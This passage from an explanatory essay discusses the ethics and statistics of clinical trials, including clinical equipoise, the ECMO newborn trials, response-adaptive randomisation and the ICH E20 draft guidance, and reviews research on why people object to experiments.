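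Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, objected that Schafer's idea confuses consent with competent medicine. If a doctor judges a treatment to be worse for this patient, all things considered, then offering it is bad practice even if the patient would consent. He added that the idea suits treatments whose different side effects are already known, but is much less useful when a trial is meant to discover whether a treatment works or what its side effects are.

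That limitation matters a great deal for unverified options. A patient can agree to a 2% risk of a seizure, but investigators cannot warn of a danger that nobody has thought of. The patient can still agree to face unknown risks, as test pilots do, and an honest investigator will say that this is what the patient is agreeing to. Such consent makes the risk the patient's own choice but does not make the risk reasonable. Newborns and unconscious patients cannot give it.

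### Clinical equipoise

Doctors have a duty to offer the best treatment they know, so a randomised trial seems to require that they have no preference between its arms. The lawyer and philosopher Charles Fried called this state equipoise. *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) describes his version as requiring the individual physician to be genuinely uncertain.

Freedman argued that few trials could meet this standard. An investigator who has spent years preparing to test a treatment usually expects it to work. Even if the investigator starts out neutral, the first pair of patients shifts the evidence as much as the last pair, so that neutrality could disappear within days. Freedman cited a breast cancer trial that failed to recruit enough patients, largely because its investigators preferred one of the treatments.

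He proposed clinical equipoise instead, which depends on the profession as a whole. A trial is ethical if it meets two conditions:

- At the start, expert clinicians disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will.
- The design makes it reasonable to expect that a successful trial would settle the disagreement.

Under Freedman's conditions, an investigator may strongly prefer one treatment as long as competent colleagues prefer the other. Freedman thought the doctor should disclose a firm preference and explain that others do not share it. His conditions also make it unethical to test a quack cancer remedy that no expert supports, however many people demand the test, or to run a trial so artificial that no practising doctor would act on the result.

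The most serious objection is that experts can disagree about two treatments even when one offers the patient better odds. Suppose the evidence gives treatment B a 70% chance of being the better one, and the better treatment saves 80% of patients while the worse saves 60%. A patient's chance of survival is then 74% with B and 66% with A. Random assignment gives 70%, four percentage points less than B. Freedman answered that medical knowledge belongs to the profession, so one doctor's hunch has no authority. This is a good defence of the doctor against a charge of malpractice, but it doesn't change the patient's lower chance of survival in the trial.

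Clinical equipoise can also fail in the opposite direction, by protecting a mistaken consensus. If every heart specialist in 1987 had been sure that suppressing extra beats saved lives, the placebo arm of CAST would have been unethical under Freedman's first condition. The trial could go ahead because some doctors still had doubts.

Other critics reject equipoise altogether. They argue that it matters only if researchers owe participants the same personal care that doctors owe their patients, and they deny that researchers do. This view makes trials easier to justify, but participants may expect their doctor to put them first, so researchers would need to explain clearly beforehand that this duty does not apply in the trial.

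### What later patients stand to gain

The remaining defence is that many people benefit when a few take risks. The statistician Paul Meier suggested that most of us would give up a modest expected gain to learn something of value, just as we accept small risks for convenience. Freedman called proposals like this "counsels of desperation". He doubted that enough people, especially the very ill, would be so generous, and noted that their doctors might refuse even if the patients agreed.

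A simple sum shows when the exchange is favourable. Suppose n patients try the new option, with an expected harm of h each. There is a probability p that the option is better, by an amount g, and a probability q that the trial will detect this. If N later patients would then receive it, trying it pays when

N × p × g × q > n × h.

For example, standard care saves 60% of patients. A new treatment has a 30% chance of saving 70% and a 70% chance of saving only 50%. A trial gives it to 100 patients and standard care to another 100. The expected harm to each patient who gets the new treatment is

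0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.04,

or four extra deaths among the 100. A trial of this size has only about a 32% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement, so the expected gain to each later patient is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.32, or just under 0.01. The trial therefore pays if there will be more than about 420 later patients. With 10,000 of them, it would save 96 lives on average at a cost of four. For a rare disease with 200, it would save two.

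Those 96 deaths are the harm of not exploring. They are easy to overlook because, if the hospital never runs the trial, the patients die of their disease under accepted care and nobody knows that they could have lived. A stimulator search that stops at its reachable optimum causes the same kind of hidden harm.

But the sum leaves out most of what people argue about. It counts deaths without regard to who dies, so a gain to strangers in ten years' time cancels a loss to someone in the trial today, much as a conservative bandit lets good results offset a bad one. The total would also be the same if the hospital forced the 100 patients to take part. Another philosopher, Don Marquis, suggested in 1983 that only an ethics of conscription seemed to justify existing practice. Freedman replied that conscription might keep trials going but would not justify them.

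The calculation also leaves out irreversible harm. Doctors who adopt the wrong treatment after the trial can switch when better evidence arrives, but a death during the trial is permanent. The calculation requires a value for h, and nobody has a reliable one for a truly unfamiliar drug, so the answer may depend mostly on an analyst's guess at the chance of a catastrophe.

Weighing the risk to a trial's participants against the benefit to later patients only compares running that trial with running none. With enough later patients, this calculation would justify giving a new antibody to six people within an hour. It is more useful to compare the trial with a safer way of learning the same thing.

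### Acceptable to the participant and to society

After the TGN1412 trial injured six volunteers, commentators argued that a risk has to be acceptable both to each participant and to society. Under this standard, large benefits to others cannot justify a risk that a participant refuses, and society can reject a risk that serves no purpose even if a volunteer accepts it.

The ten-minute gap between doses in London shows why both are needed. Even if the six men had understood and accepted the risk, the short gap would have been indefensible, because it multiplied the number of people in danger to save a few days at most.

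A trial volunteer relies on investigators who designed the risk and know more about it, whereas a mountaineer chooses the route. This difference is a reply to the objection that the second veto is paternalistic because we let people climb dangerous mountains for fun. A more practical difficulty is that an ethics committee usually exercises the veto on society's behalf, so the veto protects volunteers only if the committee asks the right questions. The London committee never asked about the gap.

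### ECMO for newborns

Doctors have argued over all these issues with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). A pump takes blood from a baby whose lungs are failing, passes it through an artificial lung and returns it to the body. This gives the lungs time to recover, but it can cause serious bleeding, including in the brain.

*Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) identifies three well-documented trials, in Michigan, Boston and the United Kingdom. They assigned infants in quite different ways.

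| Trial | Assignment | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 | Odds shifted towards the better results | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, 1989, first stage | Equal odds | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Boston, 1989, second stage | ECMO for everyone | 1 of 20 | – |
| United Kingdom, 1996 | Equal odds | 30 of 93 (32%) | 54 of 92 (59%) |

The Michigan investigators used a rule called randomised play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. When an infant survives, they add a ball for the treatment that infant received. When an infant dies, they add one for the other treatment. The first infant got ECMO and survived, and the second got conventional care and died, leaving three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. If every later infant on ECMO survived, there was about a one in four chance that no other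 infant would receive conventional care, and none did.

The comparison between the arms was very weak. If one of the 12 infants was going to die whatever the treatment, there was a one in twelve chance that it would be the one in the conventional arm. A handful of cases was enough to show that TGN1412 was dangerous, but death and survival are both common among critically ill babies, so a single death was little evidence against conventional treatment.

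The 11 survivors were better evidence, because if 40% of them would have died under conventional care, the chance that all 11 would have lived anyway is 0.6¹¹, or 0.4%. But the 40% has to be estimated from other infants, who may have been more seriously ill, and randomisation is supposed to make that kind of comparison unnecessary.

The first trial did not persuade many doctors, and *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) names its extreme imbalance as a motive for the second. In the second trial, doctors in Boston assigned infants to ECMO or conventional care with equal odds until four had died in one arm, then gave everyone the other treatment. The four infants died under conventional care, when some doctors already believed that ECMO would have saved them. Consent was also disputed, as *Pediatric ECMO Research* notes. The Boston doctors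 asked only the parents of infants assigned to ECMO, so the other parents did not know that their child was in a trial.

The British trial ended the argument about ECMO for newborns. It randomised infants to conventional care or to referral to one of five ECMO centres, and its organisers stopped recruiting early because the advantage of ECMO was clear. ECMO saved about one extra infant for every four referred. The result did not carry over to adults with respiratory failure, for whom *Ethics in extracorporeal life support* reports that only one of four trials found a benefit.

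### Did shifting the odds reduce harm?

Unequal allocation in the Michigan trial probably saved about two lives within the trial. An equal split would have put five more infants in the conventional arm, and at Boston's death rate two of them would have died. However, the trial arguably failed Freedman's second condition, because a comparison with only one conventionally treated infant could not be expected to settle the dispute.

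The trial's small size contributed at least as much to the later deaths as the rule did. Suppose the investigators had split the 12 infants equally, and three of the six under conventional care had died and none of the six on ECMO. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 11, so it would have been no more convincing than the actual result.

In a large trial, shifting the odds of assignment toward the better-performing treatment can save lives and still leave enough evidence to detect a benefit. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* presents a rule that keeps the split of patients between treatments close to a calculated target. In 99% of 10,000 simulated ECMO trials, more than 52 infants still received conventional care, enough for at least a 94% chance of detecting the benefit. The British trial assigned 92 infants to conventional care. At the death rates it observed,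 moving 40 of them to ECMO would have prevented about 11 deaths and left 52 in conventional care.

### The dispute over response-adaptive randomisation

Response-adaptive randomisation, which changes the odds of assignment as results come in, began with Thompson's method of 1933. Few investigators used it for about 20 years after the Michigan trial, but it has since returned in well-known trials such as I-SPY 2, for breast cancer, and REMAP-CAP, for pneumonia and later COVID-19. Statisticians still disagree sharply about it. Robertson and colleagues quote one, Peter Thall, who advises people to "Just Say No" when offered the method.

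Thall's main evidence comes from simulated trials of up to 200 patients, in which Thompson sampling had as much as a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. If a coin toss decided each patient's treatment, the chance would be less than 10%.

This is a real defect, though less alarming than it sounds. Pawel and Held (2025), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, note that the risk of assigning more patients to the worse treatment is greatest when the treatments differ little, which is also when a wrong assignment does least harm. If survival differs by five percentage points, having 20 more patients in the worse arm than in the better one leads to an average of 0.5 more deaths than an equal split. But some surpluses would be much larger, and an accidental imbalance weakens the evidence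 without helping anybody.

Investigators can restrain the method by starting with a period of equal odds, or by never letting the odds go beyond 90 to 10. Pawel and Held build the restraint into the statistics. Their method allows for the possibility that the treatments are equally good, and gives the next patient the new treatment with probability

P(new treatment better) + ½ × P(no difference).

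After the first two Michigan infants, Thompson sampling would give the third an 83% chance of ECMO if every survival rate was considered equally likely at the start. If the investigators had also started with a 50% belief that the treatments were equally good, that belief would have fallen to 40%, and their belief that ECMO was better would be 50%. Adding half of the 40% to the 50% would give the third infant a 70% chance of ECMO. When the treatments are equally good, the chance of assigning either one approaches 50% under this second method as data accumulate, but keeps fluctuating under Thompson sampling.

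Robertson and colleagues take neither side, but object that critics often reject all adaptive randomisation methods because of the faults of one. The case for adaptive randomisation is stronger when a trial has many arms. If one of five treatments is clearly best, equal randomisation gives four in five patients a worse one. The case is also stronger for a rare disease, because the patients in the trial may be a large share of everyone who will ever need the treatment. With a common disease, most patients are outside the trial, so getting a clear answer soon matters more than the trial patients' odds of receiving the best treatment.

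Once the odds of assignment reach 80 to 20, the trial's own data favour one arm, but one patient in five still gets the other. This is ethically unacceptable if the individual doctor must be uncertain which arm is better, but acceptable under clinical equipoise as long as the results would not convince a sceptical expert.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators are cautious about the method. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. It acknowledges that adapting the odds can expose fewer participants to an inferior treatment. The main problem it raises is that the patients or their background care may change during the trial.

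Suppose a new treatment has no effect, but survival rises from 50% in the first 100 patients to 70% in the next 100 because general care improves. The investigators split the first 100 equally between the new treatment and a control. By luck, four more patients survive with the new treatment, so the investigators give it to 80 of the next 100.

| | New treatment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 27 of 50 survive | 23 of 50 survive |
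| Next 100 patients | 56 of 80 survive | 14 of 20 survive |
| All | 83 of 130 (64%) | 37 of 70 (53%) |

The totals show an 11-point benefit that does not exist. The new treatment leads by eight points in the first stage of 100 patients and by none in the second stage of 100, an average of four. Those four points are due to chance, which a statistical test allows for. The other seven come from the improvement in care, and comparing the arms within each stage removes them. One approach in the draft applies this principle by having investigators change the odds only once or a few times and combine the results from each stage using weights they chose beforehand.

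The draft also asks investigators to specify and justify the rule in advance, and to keep the sponsoring company out of its operation. They should limit what outsiders can infer from the assignment odds, because anyone who learns that the split is 80 to 20 knows which treatment is ahead. The draft discourages rules that leave nothing to chance, such as always repeating a treatment after a success, because staff can predict the next assignment.

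*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies and European industry groups complained that they would have to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than an ordinary one. Given the table above, the extra work seems reasonable for changing the odds, but less so for stopping early when a treatment clearly works. E20 was not among the guidelines that ICH completed in June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). Until ICH finishes it, each region's existing guidance remains valid, including the FDA's from 2019.

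### Why people object to experiments

Many people seem to share the intuition behind the strict argument even when neither option is new or worrying. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants in nine areas of life. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, or of giving everyone policy B, without any test, but they disapproved of randomly assigning people to A or B to find out which was better.

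Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn challenged the statistics in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019). Suppose one person rates policy A at 4 and policy B at 2, another rates them the other way round, and each rates an experiment comparing them as low as the policy they like less. Both policies then average 3 and the experiment averages 2. The experiment looks less popular than either policy, although neither person rates it below the policy they like less. When the researchers corrected for this in seven of the nine scenarios, the aversion to experiments disappeared.

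To settle the matter, researchers had to ask the same people about both policies and the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) did this in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, using five studies with preregistered analyses, and found that people often object to an experiment while approving of both things it compares. The effect is therefore real for some people but not all, and averaging may explain part of the original result. The two groups of researchers had a stake in opposite answers, so a replication by a third group would be useful.

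These objections are not evidence that experiments are wrong. If nobody knows whether A or B is better, a person assigned at random is no worse off than one who gets whichever policy an official chose. People may assume that someone in charge does know, in which case randomising would withhold the better option from half of them. Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows which treatment is better and asking for their help in finding out. Doctors can honestly say this at the start of most trials, but not in the later stages of an adaptive one, when four patients in five are getting the same treatment because it appears to work better.
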